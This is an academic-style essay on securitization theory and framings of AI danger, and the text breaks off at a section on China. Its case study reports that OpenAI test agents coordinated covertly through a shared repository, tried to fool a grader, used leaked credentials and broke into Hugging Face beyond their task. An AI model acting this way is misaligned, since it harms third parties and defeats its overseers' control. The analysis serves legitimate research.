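# Securitization theory and the framing of advanced AI as an accident risk

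## What securitization theory says

Securitization theory is a framework in international relations that explains how people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival, and how that acceptance lets governments take steps that ordinary political rules would forbid. Scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, known as the Copenhagen School, developed it between the late 1980s and the late 1990s. Most work using the theory has dealt with migration, religion, the environment and disease.

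Securitization theory bears on advanced AI because people describe the dangers of AI in competing ways. Some present AI as a source of power that a rival state must not get first. Others use an accident framing, in which the danger is unintended system failure that engineering and shared precautions can reduce and that every state has reason to avoid. The accident framing might keep AI out of emergency politics and make it easier for the United States and China to cooperate. But security officials could also adopt the language of accidents and use it in the rivalry. Judging which expectation is right requires a precise definition of securitization and clear criteria for what counts as evidence that it has happened.

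### Security as a speech act

As the Cold War ended, security scholars disagreed about whether their field should study only military force or also poverty, pollution and migration. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Ole Wæver objected that those who wanted to widen the field still assumed, like the traditionalists, that security exists as a fact before anyone talks about it and that more of it is always better. He thought the widening had no natural stopping point, since "security" would end up meaning everything politically desirable. He also thought that, because of the word's history, calling pollution a security problem invites the state to respond as if to an attack, which is not always a better way to deal with it.

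Wæver began with what happens when someone in authority uses the word "security". He drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, in which saying something also performs an action. A person who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, is entering a marriage rather than describing one. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, sets out Austin's distinction between the words themselves, what the speaker does in uttering them (warning, promising), and their effect on listeners. Such utterances succeed or fail rather than being true or false, and their success depends on what Austin called felicity conditions. A wedding vow has no effect if the person conducting the ceremony has no authority to marry anyone.

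In securitization theory, a state representative who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to stop it by whatever means are necessary. Wæver traces that right to the logic of war, in which a state's survival as a sovereign unit is at stake and every other question has to wait. The same reasoning can apply to an economic collapse or a political movement if someone can argue that failing to deal with it would make all other questions irrelevant. The marks of a security problem are therefore urgency, a claim to extraordinary means, and a threat that could stop a political community from governing itself.

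Wæver concludes from this that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so", and that people in office can use the label to get control of an issue. He also denies that security and insecurity are opposites, since both involve a security problem. A country has security if it has a response to the problem and insecurity if it does not. A country without such a problem does not talk in these terms, and adding security will not bring a country that has one to that condition. That takes desecuritization, which moves an issue out of existential-threat politics and usually back into normal politics, where people settle it through open debate, trade-offs, law and regulation.

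Speech acts can also fail, and Wæver's main example is 1989. For decades the communist governments of Central and Eastern Europe had answered challenges by invoking order and the survival of the system. On his reading, nobody in the ruling elites would make that appeal in the final crisis, and the regimes collapsed from the center. Wæver concedes that this surprised him, although he had written earlier the same year that the possibility of failure is part of the meaning of a speech act.

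### Five components and a scale

The full version of the theory came with Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, in *Security* (1998). It has five components.

The securitizing actor is whoever declares that something faces a threat to its existence. Political leaders and governments do this most often, but bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups can also try. The referent object is the thing that the actor says is under threat and has a claim to survive. It is usually a state, but it can also be a national identity, an industry or an animal species. When it is something as large as humanity, the term is macrosecuritization. An introductory text from E-International Relations, an online publisher, uses suicide bombing to show why it is useful to name the referent object. Speakers often call such attacks a "global" threat, though the attacks worry people in some places far more than in others.

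An existential threat is a danger that would end the referent object, or end it as the kind of thing it is. A conquered state, for example, may keep its people and cities but no longer exist as a sovereign state. A minister who warns only that a technology is costly or hazardous has not yet described an existential threat. Scholars have other names for weaker kinds of warning, such as Olaf Corry's "riskification".

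The audience is the people whose acceptance the actor needs. The actor wants them to accept exceptional measures, which are steps that ordinary political rules would not allow, such as secrecy, emergency powers or force. Presenting an issue as an existential threat is a securitizing move. It becomes securitization only if the audience accepts it.

The 1998 book also places issues on a scale, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarizes. A non-politicized issue is not publicly debated or dealt with by the state. A politicized issue is part of public policy, so governments make decisions about it, spend money on it and argue over it under the usual rules. A securitized issue has moved beyond those rules. An issue can move in either direction, and its position depends on how people handle it, not on how much harm it does. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than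 terrorists do, yet most societies handle road deaths through ordinary regulation. Since September 2001, governments have used terrorism to justify large-scale surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and war.

Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, quotes the 1998 book's three "facilitating conditions", which help a move succeed but don't guarantee it. First, the speaker has to follow the grammar of security, which means talking in terms of survival, urgency and priority over everything else. Second, the speaker needs a position of authority in the eyes of the audience. Third, the alleged threat needs features that make the claim easier to believe. A general, for example, is more convincing when pointing to tanks on the border than to a fall in exports.

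### A worked case: Covid-19 in France

Baele and Thomson treat the Covid-19 pandemic as a textbook case of securitization. In March 2020 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, declared that France was "at war" with the virus. He called his decisions unprecedented in peacetime and said they were necessary to protect citizens and the cohesion of the nation.

Macron is the securitizing actor. The referent objects are the lives of French citizens and the nation as a functioning whole, and the virus is the existential threat. The audience is the French public and the officials and legislators whose cooperation the government needed. The exceptional measures are the restrictions on movement and ordinary life that he asked the audience to accept. All three facilitating conditions were favorable because he used the language of war, held the highest office in the country, and was speaking about a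 disease that people already feared.

The president's speech alone is only a securitizing move. If the public had ignored the restrictions and the police had declined to enforce them, the move would have failed. Securitization begins when enough of the audience accepts both that the virus threatens survival and that this threat justifies rules they would otherwise reject. In much of the world this happened quickly, and people lived under curfews and lockdowns that no health ministry could have introduced as routine policy. Acceptance did not have to be unanimous. Politicians in various countries demanded more parliamentary scrutiny, more proportionate rules and fewer limits on personal freedom, but these demands disputed the extent of the measures more than the existence of the danger.

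Sweden's leaders faced the same virus but resisted securitizing language and appealed to individual responsibility, so the danger alone did not determine how a government would present it.

In the French case, it is harder to tell why people comply. Those who stay at home during a lockdown may accept that the nation is at war, or they may fear a fine or falling ill, and their behavior looks the same in each case.

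### Who the audience is, and how anyone can tell that it agrees

This difficulty recurs throughout the literature. In the 1998 book, a securitizing move becomes a securitization only when the audience accepts it, yet Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, count the audience among the least developed concepts in the original theory. The book defines the audience as those whom the act attempts to convince, which does not help a researcher identify them. Its test of acceptance is that the argument must gain enough "resonance" to give the actor a platform for legitimate emergency measures, but nobody has explained how to measure resonance. Nicole Jackson proposed a change in policy as the indicator, but policies change by degrees. Also, if a new policy is the evidence that the audience accepted the threat, a researcher can no longer use that acceptance to explain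 the policy.

A securitizing actor also usually has more than one audience. Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations of a speaker. Paul Roe's study of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003 shows why the difference matters. Tony Blair won a vote in Parliament without winning the public's moral support, and the invasion went ahead. Balzacq and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look for the "enabling audience", the one whose consent empowers the actor to act.

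That audience may be small. When Barack Obama spoke about the Ebola epidemic in West Africa on September 16, 2014, he described it as a potential threat to global security and announced a military command center in Liberia. Baele and Thomson quote him as saying that he had told his staff two months earlier to treat the epidemic as a national security priority, and that the general in charge was already in Liberia. Much of the persuading that mattered had probably taken place inside the government before the public heard the argument.

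Stritzel goes further and argues that the theory rests on two ideas that do not fit together. One is that uttering "security" is itself the act, which leaves the audience little to do. The other is that speaker and audience negotiate over what counts as a threat, so the utterance's success depends on who the speaker is, who is listening and what has happened before. Thierry Balzacq made a similar point in 2005, when he described securitization as an interaction within a particular social situation. Stritzel also asks how the model applies when the speaker is a dictator, whose listeners may be silent because they are afraid. This matters for any comparison between the United States and China. Juha Vuori, who studied Chinese cases, concluded that the theory can work in non-democratic settings if researchers adapt its ideas of audience and of extraordinary politics.

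In the Copenhagen reply, Wæver concedes that the audience needs a better definition and probably a division into kinds, but he does not accept that the social setting explains everything. He holds that a successful speech act can create meaning and authority that the setting did not already contain, and that this makes speaking security a political choice. Vuori agrees, and argues that a researcher can take context seriously without turning the theory into an account of social causes. *Politics, security, theory* (2011), Wæver's answer to a decade of criticism, proposes clarifying what kind of theory this is before deciding where causal mechanisms belong in the analysis.

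That is a reasonable defense of the theory's philosophical core, but it doesn't answer the practical question. The enabling audience is the best available tool for answering it. A researcher can ask whose consent a measure required, in law or in practice, and then look for that consent in votes, budgets, court rulings or compliance. If nobody can identify such an audience, the evidence supports only the claim that a securitizing move took place.

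### Exception or routine

Scholars who disagree about the audience still assume that securitization involves a public claim and a break with normal rules. The Paris School, whose best-known members are Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, doubts both assumptions. In *European non-traditional security theory*, Stuart Croft lists their work as a separate "insecuritization theory".

Bigo studied police officers, border guards and intelligence officers. As Balzacq and colleagues describe his argument, these security professionals owe their influence to the belief that they know more about threats than others do. They work in the same networks and come to treat migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as parts of one "security continuum". Asylum seekers then become subject to police checks and watchlists without any leader having declared an emergency. Balzacq found something similar in the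 European Union's information systems, where links between databases spread security work to new agencies and changed how their staff saw their jobs. Tugba Basaran examined the waiting zones inside airports, where border authorities hold people who have not been formally admitted to the country. Governments set up these zones through ordinary laws, even though the zones look like a clear example of an exceptional measure.

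If this is right, researchers who wait for a dramatic speech or an emergency decree will miss many cases of securitization. The audience also loses its importance, because nobody needs to persuade the public before connecting two databases.

The Copenhagen School can reply that Wæver wanted a criterion that separates security from the rest of politics, because he thought the concept would have no explanatory value if it covered everything. A database that nobody defends in the name of survival may be intrusive or unjust, but if it counts as securitization, it is hard to say why a tax audit does not. The school can also explain many routine practices as results of earlier securitizations. Wæver describes how communist governments had built the link between "order" and the system's survival into their institutions, so they did not have to argue for it each time. The 1998 book calls this institutionalized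 securitization. Military secrecy is another example, since officials classify documents every day without making a public case for it because the public accepted long ago that national defense requires it.

This answer works well for armies and intelligence services. It is weaker for Basaran's waiting zones, where it is hard to find a founding claim about survival that an audience accepted. Balzacq and colleagues do not ask researchers to choose between analyzing speeches and analyzing practices, and they report that many studies now do both.

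The choice affects how one describes AI policy. Suppose a government extends export licensing, staff vetting and classification to AI companies step by step under existing laws. Under the Copenhagen criterion, AI remains a politicized issue until someone ties those steps to survival and the relevant audience agrees. Bigo would say securitization is already well under way. The Copenhagen criterion is stricter and easier to test, but analysts who use it can recognize a change late.

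### Securitized dangers can be real

Securitization theory contains no test of whether a danger exists, because of its origin in Austin's work. The analyst studies whether a claim about a threat succeeded and what it made possible, and a claim can succeed whether or not it is true. Before the Iraq war, George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein held usable weapons of mass destruction, which Hussein did not have. The same five components describe this false claim and the true one governments made in 2020, when they persuaded their citizens that a new virus was deadly.

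Wæver never suggested that threats are only words. He notes that a country facing a foreign army needs adequate military strength as well as a speech about security. He also says that being unintentional does not make environmental damage less serious, although he doubts that it belongs under "security". In a later dispute, Wæver and Buzan (2020) explained in *Racism, Reading and Responsibility* that they had cited Samuel Huntington's "clash of civilizations" as an example of securitization and did not share his view. Analyzing a securitization does not mean endorsing it or, by the same reasoning, refuting it.

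Calling AI "securitized" is therefore a claim about politics. It means that someone presented AI, or a rival's possession of it, as an existential threat to a referent object, and that the relevant audience accepted both the threat and a case for exceptional measures. People who disagree about whether advanced AI could kill everyone can examine the same speeches, votes and laws and agree on whether this has happened.

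Scholars of the Copenhagen School generally favor normal politics because they think emergency thinking weakens democratic control and encourages escalation between states. Other scholars disagree. Rita Floyd has proposed criteria under which a securitization would be morally right, and some writers on climate change want more securitization of their issue, to mobilize resources that ordinary politics has not supplied. Both sides can believe the danger is real and still disagree about whether emergency politics is a good way to deal with it. Someone who argues against securitizing AI may therefore be at least as worried about it as someone who argues in favor.

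## Threat, risk and accident as three descriptions of one danger

People who agree that advanced AI could do great harm may still describe the danger differently, as a threat, a risk or an accident. These words are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech, but scholars of security and of technological disasters define them more narrowly. A government will look for different causes and remedies depending on which description it adopts.

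### Threats and risks

The Copenhagen School uses "threat" to mean a direct cause of harm, such as an approaching army or a deadly virus. Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) reserves "risk" for the conditions that make harm possible. An enemy fleet heading for a port is a threat. A port that keeps all its fuel in one tank at the water's edge faces a risk even when no fleet is in sight.

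Corry uses the term "riskification" for presenting an issue as a set of conditions that people must manage. He was responding to writers who held that risk had become the new form of security, extending exceptional measures to hypothetical dangers and making those measures permanent. Corry thought these writers had merged two kinds of speech act, and he used the distinction to question the common claim that governments had securitized climate change.

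In *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2024) compared threat-based and risk-based securitization with normal politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) adapted the comparison in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, their study of how Americans talk about AI. The comparison covers the grammar of a claim, the action it calls for and what it justifies.

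| | Threat | Risk | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Something will directly harm a valued referent object and may end it | Certain conditions could lead to harm to something people can govern | People can measure the issue, adapt to it and change it |
| Political imperative | Defend the object from an outside danger | Govern the object better and make it more resilient | Get the most benefit by weighing this good against others |
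| Effect | Justifies secrecy and unconstrained action in the name of survival | Justifies precautions, such as safety margins | Justifies trade-offs |

Suppose a new AI model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations. A minister who says a rival state will use it to black out the country, and asks for secret powers to stop that, is describing a threat. A regulator who makes power companies keep manual controls in case such an attack succeeds is treating the same model as a risk. In normal politics, legislators would ask what the manual controls cost and whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

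Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster doubted that talk of risk is so mild. In *Governing Terrorism Through Risk* (2007), they examined policy after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and argued that governments were treating terrorism as a risk that nobody could calculate but that was too catastrophic to ignore. Officials who reason this way plan for the worst case, aim for zero risk and act on suspicion without proof. Surveillance and detention then look like precautions. These measures have no natural end and insecurity becomes permanent, because nobody can show that a risk has fallen to zero, whereas an enemy can surrender. In *Riskification and the production of threat*, Aanonsen and Knudsen compared an American system for detecting network intrusions with parts of Prevent, a British counter-terrorism program. They too describe the profiling and management of risk as the default way of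 governing security.

*Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) argues that apocalyptic images of climate change rarely lead to exceptional measures and mostly support ordinary risk management, but also that this management depends on those images for its legitimacy. Describing climate change as a threat and managing it as a risk are therefore not fully separate.

A likely reason for the contrast is that climate officials mostly manage emissions and flood defenses, while counter-terrorism officials manage people they suspect. AI policy could resemble either. For example, it could require companies to test their models before release, as climate policy might, or screen researchers by nationality, which is closer to counter-terrorism.

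### Accidents

Calling a danger a threat or a risk tells an audience how to handle it, whereas calling it an accident is a claim about how the harm came about. It means nobody intended the harm and some system failed or behaved in a way its designers did not want.

That definition does not limit how bad an accident can be or how a government will respond to it. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant was an accident, and the Soviet authorities responded with secrecy and mass evacuation. The coronavirus had no intentions either, yet Macron said France was at war with it. So a government can securitize an accident, and showing that a danger is unintended does not by itself return it to normal politics.

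The best-known theory of accidents also gives engineers little reason for confidence. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow started from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators, misled about how much water the reactor held, cut back the emergency cooling. None of these faults would have caused a disaster alone, and nobody had planned for the combination.

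Perrow argued that two properties of a system make such accidents unavoidable in the long run. The first is complexity, meaning that parts of the system interact in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people cannot intervene before a fault spreads. He called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because the system's structure produces them, even if they happen rarely. Adding safety devices may not help, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow therefore recommended abandoning nuclear power.

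Other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and fast-moving but have few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backup staff and a culture in which junior people can stop an operation. The dispute is hard to settle because both sides would expect a long safe record before a rare accident. It matters for AI because the accident framing assumes that engineering and shared precautions can reduce the danger. Someone who accepts Perrow's argument could call AI an accident problem and conclude that nobody should build the most dangerous systems.

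AI researchers often divide AI's dangers into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which a person uses it to do harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the circumstances and incentives under which people make decisions. For example, better sensors might make a country's nuclear missiles easier to find and so pressure its leaders to fire early in a crisis, even if no sensor malfunctions and nobody misuses one.

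Zwetsloot and Dafoe's categories can apply to the same event. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her, but the engineers had switched off its emergency braking because it reacted too often. That looks like an accident, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe also pointed to the competitive pressure the engineers were under when they traded safety for a smoother ride. Repairing the car would not remove that pressure.

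A similar division now appears in diplomatic proposals. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, takes three categories from the International AI Safety Report: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. Xiao uses systemic risk for matters such as child protection and employment, and expects it to be the least politically sensitive category. But structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense includes rivalry between states, which is highly sensitive.

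### Who is qualified to judge

If AI danger is a matter of system failure, engineers seem best placed to judge it. Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum called this way of presenting an issue technification. It presents the issue as one that only technical experts can judge, and the experts' aims as politically neutral. *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009) identifies technification as one of the features that set cybersecurity apart from other kinds of security.

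Describing a danger as an accident can calm the politics around it. Engineers from rival countries can compare how a system fails without first agreeing on which government is more dangerous, and a discussion of faulty sensors gives politicians fewer chances to talk about enemies.

Hansen and Nissenbaum worried more about the opposite effect. Most citizens cannot check a claim about malicious code, so an expert who says that a network faces disaster has unusual authority. The technical language can also hide the political choices within a securitization and make them harder to contest. Even if a company correctly reports that its model is below the threshold for dangerous capabilities, someone still decided how much danger was acceptable and for what benefit. In normal politics people argue about such trade-offs in the open. Technification can therefore take an issue out of emergency politics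 without returning it to public debate. Readers can check for this by asking whether outsiders can see the evidence and challenge the threshold.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that takes actions on a computer, step by step, to complete a task. Much of what outsiders know comes from two accounts published on August 26: METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

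METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. When METR reports that agents believed or wanted something, it is mostly summarizing this text. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on another AI system to read most of them, and they warn that it made mistakes.

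The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent receives software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in isolated environments, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or one another, but they could install software through a shared repository called Artifactory.

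There had been warnings since May, when agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory during training. OpenAI writes in its technical report that a security alert on June 27 led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the repository as a message board, and that the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run. On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents took the repository down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on July 7.

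The next day an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create folders in the repository and used a folder's name to ask for help. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had joined the new message board and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours of the board's creation they had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags, but they spent days trying to fool a grader.

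The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find information about the grader there. On July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. On July 11 agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's servers reveal private data, and by that afternoon they were running their own commands on those servers. METR counts about 700 agents in the attack. A large share of them stopped running early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

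Both companies first described the attack before they knew all of this. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. When OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its role on July 21, it described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. METR's later analysis suggests a different main goal. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 were mainly trying to understand the grader, and about 30 were mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' records. These proportions are rough because an AI system sorted the agents and METR did not have time to check the results carefully.

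### The same break-in described three ways

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a threat from an "attacker" and "adversary" whose identity was still unknown. The cause is an intrusion, the culprit is whoever ran the agents, and the remedy is to expel the intruder, replace the stolen credentials and inform the police. After OpenAI came forward, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) presented the model itself as the culprit.

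This is a threat in the ordinary sense used in cybersecurity. Hugging Face did not say that anything's survival was at stake or ask for exceptional measures, so its announcement was not a securitizing move. But for several days the public knew that an unidentified operator had sent a swarm of AI agents into an important American technology company, and an official could easily have turned the announcement into a securitizing move by blaming a rival state. Xiao warns that when trust is low, a government may have little time to tell a technical failure from an attack, and may retaliate.

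The risk description covers the conditions that made the break-in possible. OpenAI reports that before July its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had large budgets and a shared repository, and the company had not used its system for monitoring their reasoning in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. On this account there is no single culprit, responsibility lies with whoever governs the conditions, and the remedy is a larger margin of safety. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

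Described as an accident, the break-in is a chain of particular events that nobody wanted. OpenAI's technical report calls the agents' actions "unintended" and attributes them to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. Under this description, people are guilty of carelessness at most, and the remedy is to investigate, repair and share the lessons.

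Perrow would accept that there was a confluence but dispute that it was unexpected. Tens of thousands of agents sharing one repository form a complex system in his sense, and such systems produce unplanned interactions. "Rare" is also doubtful, because METR has documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But Perrow's other condition, tight coupling, fits badly. The first notes appeared two months before the break-in, and the staff who looked into the June 27 alert had time to stop the test, which they would not have had in a tightly coupled system. The researchers who studied aircraft carriers would see this as an ordinary failure to act on a warning, which better procedures could prevent.

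A structural account would need to explain why OpenAI resumed testing so soon after the repository failed. OpenAI admits that its stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity", which suggests a trade-off between speed and safety, but neither investigation established that competition caused the decision to resume.

OpenAI's technical report also uses the language of threat. It compares the agents' behavior to that of "traditional threat actors" and predicts that hostile groups will build such swarms on purpose. OpenAI could thus describe the event in one document as both an accident and a preview of an attack. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the first is about what happened in July and the second is about what someone else might do with the same capabilities.

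### When a system pursues a goal nobody gave it

The programmer Simon Willison called the event an "accidental cyberattack" (Willison 2026, in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). The phrase sounds like a contradiction because cyberattacks are normally deliberate.

The answer depends partly on whose purpose is meant. No person at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw in the target software. But the agents planned the attack over several days and often wrote that it was outside their task. One justified continuing on the grounds that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. If a dog slips through an open gate and bites a neighbor, the owner can truthfully call it an accident, although the dog meant to bite.

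One can also deny that the goal was new. Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) presents the episode as an example of how aggressively agents may pursue the objectives people assign them. That fits the agents that wanted to pass their own tests, but it fits less well with those that ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the others, or that collected credentials because they might be useful to what they called the "collective". Nobody had assigned them the goal of helping the collective. OpenAI believes that this goal grew out of training, in which some models learned to work in teams and some were rewarded for cheating. METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose, so this explanation rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

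The evidence does not support treating the agents as an enemy of Hugging Face or of people in general. They were looking for information about a grader. METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from humans, though the AI system that searched for such signs was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. A few agents refused to take part on ethical grounds. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach rejects the "rogue AI" label and asks readers to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted.

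Still, "accident" is misleading if it suggests a broken part, because agents can look for a way around a repair. OpenAI closed one route through its repository on July 5 and 6, and by July 8 agents had found another. To prevent a repeat, engineers have to plan as they would against an intelligent intruder, even though there is no human intruder. METR's proposals also combine the ideas of accident and threat. It wants independent investigations into root causes, as after a plane crash, but it also wants them to establish the agents' "motives".

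The word "accident" remains accurate if it means only that no human intended the harm. That meaning also matters most between states, because a government deciding whether to retaliate needs to know whether another government ordered the attack. But the victim usually cannot establish this alone. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to study and still could not tell who was behind them. The proof that nobody had ordered the break-in was in OpenAI's instructions and transcripts, which outsiders saw because OpenAI gave them access.

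## AI as a threat to the nation and as a threat to humanity

The break-in at Hugging Face harmed one company. Some claims about AI concern survival, and the people who make them disagree about whose survival is at stake. Some mean a state, usually the United States or China, that could lose a contest for the technology, and others mean the human species. These two referent objects lead to different policies. A government guards against rivals to protect its own country, but it needs those rivals to cooperate if it wants to protect humanity.

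### Two vocabularies in American documents

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied how influential Americans present AI as a security issue. They collected 25 speech acts from government bodies, technical organizations and individual experts, and the press (CNN and the *New York Times*). They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

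"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had 383 and "adversary" 255. "Catastrophic" appeared with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarization", while "adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. These pairings are few, but they suggest that Americans who wrote about catastrophe tended to discuss regulation, and those who wrote about adversaries tended to discuss military responses.

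The contrast is clearest in two official documents, a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the codings in the commission's report and 1.60 percent in Biden's order. "Regulation" made up 3.34 percent in the report and 20.32 percent in the order. The commissioners referred to China 696 times. The most common code in Biden's order was "risk", at 42.24 percent.

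Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the commission used the grammar of threats and the White House the grammar of risks. They still count Biden's order as a form of securitization, because it treated AI as different from other risks and connected it to national security. Only two of the 25 texts belonged to normal politics. One was a speech on AI and development by Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, in which he named no enemy and nothing that needed protection.

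Their main explanation is that officials talk about AI in terms of their own jobs. A commission on national security looks for threats, while officials who write rules for companies look for risks they can regulate. They also considered whether the difference depended on the president, since most of the threat language dated from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk language from Biden's, but they found too few documents to decide. Trump's 2019 order had a section on protecting the American advantage in AI, but his 2020 order on AI in federal agencies treated security more as risk management.

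The sample is small, with only 25 texts, all American and from 2024 or earlier. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not report having two people code the same passages independently, so the percentages may depend on one reader's judgment. They cite the commission's 2019 interim report, but 696 mentions of China would be a lot for that document, and the count may come from the much longer 2021 final report. Some of the results follow almost directly from the choice of text. For example, "militarization" reached 43.7 percent in a Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security. Trump revoked Biden's order, their main example of risk language, in January 2025.

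Threat language has continued since then. In February 2026 the US Marine Corps' university press published Zweibelson's article *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, which argues that conventional military strategy cannot contain artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

All of this is evidence of securitizing moves, but counting words in a speaker's text cannot show whether an audience accepted the claim. In 2024, for instance, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another body that advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. This was an exceptional measure that the commission had no power to adopt.

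### What "safety" means in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

Documents from one country also cannot show whether other governments have the same danger in mind. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China to explain why governments that all speak of safety and risk write such different rules. The texts date from 2023 to 2025 and include Biden's order, the EU's AI Act and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

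Their program moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts and recorded which terms fell inside it together. It scored each pair of terms with a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x, y) is the share of windows that contain both terms, and p(x) and p(y) are the shares that contain each. A score of 1 means that the terms always appear together, and 0 means that they appear together as often as expected by chance. In the American texts, "safety" appears in 280 windows and "robustness" in 15. The published scores imply about 2,000 windows in total, so the two words would share about two windows by chance. They share 14, which gives a score of 0.383. Guo and Zhang then linked the associated terms into a network for each jurisdiction and measured which terms had the most links and which were linked to other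 well-connected terms.

In the European network, the term with the most links was "high risk", the legal category that triggers most of the AI Act's obligations, and the word closest to "safety" was "health", at 0.517. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product that needs a certificate, much like a medical device. In the American network, "risk" had the most links, and the most influential terms were areas of use such as education, employment and finance. The words closest to "safety" were "robustness" and "reliability", which suggests that AI is viewed as an engineered system that has to perform well. In the Chinese network, the central term was *anquan*, which means both safety and security. Its closest neighbor was "stability", at 0.242, and the most influential terms concerned generated content and its labeling. In Guo and Zhang's reading, China governs AI as social infrastructure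 to maintain public order.

They call the result "structural incommensurability". Officials from the three jurisdictions can agree on a sentence about AI safety but administer different things under that name. They argue that technical adjustments to the rules will not remove these differences.

The American finding is much weaker than the European one. When a 15-word window moves forward one word at a time, each use of a word falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15 windows of the American texts, so its link with "safety" probably comes from one sentence. "Health" appears in 975 windows of the European texts, 715 of which also contain "safety".

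The comparison is also less informative about securitization than its framing suggests. Guo and Zhang assume that all three governments have securitized AI. But under the Copenhagen School's criterion, certifying a product or registering a model with a regulator is normal politics unless someone defends the requirement as necessary for survival. They also argue that governments regulating different objects cannot be competing over a single one. This does not follow, because the United States and China can both want the most capable models even if their regulators define safety differently.

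A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean a reliable system, a secure state or both, and an English translator has to choose. Having one word for both ideas makes it harder for foreigners to know which one Chinese officials are discussing, though it doesn't prove that the officials fail to distinguish them.

### Securitization in China

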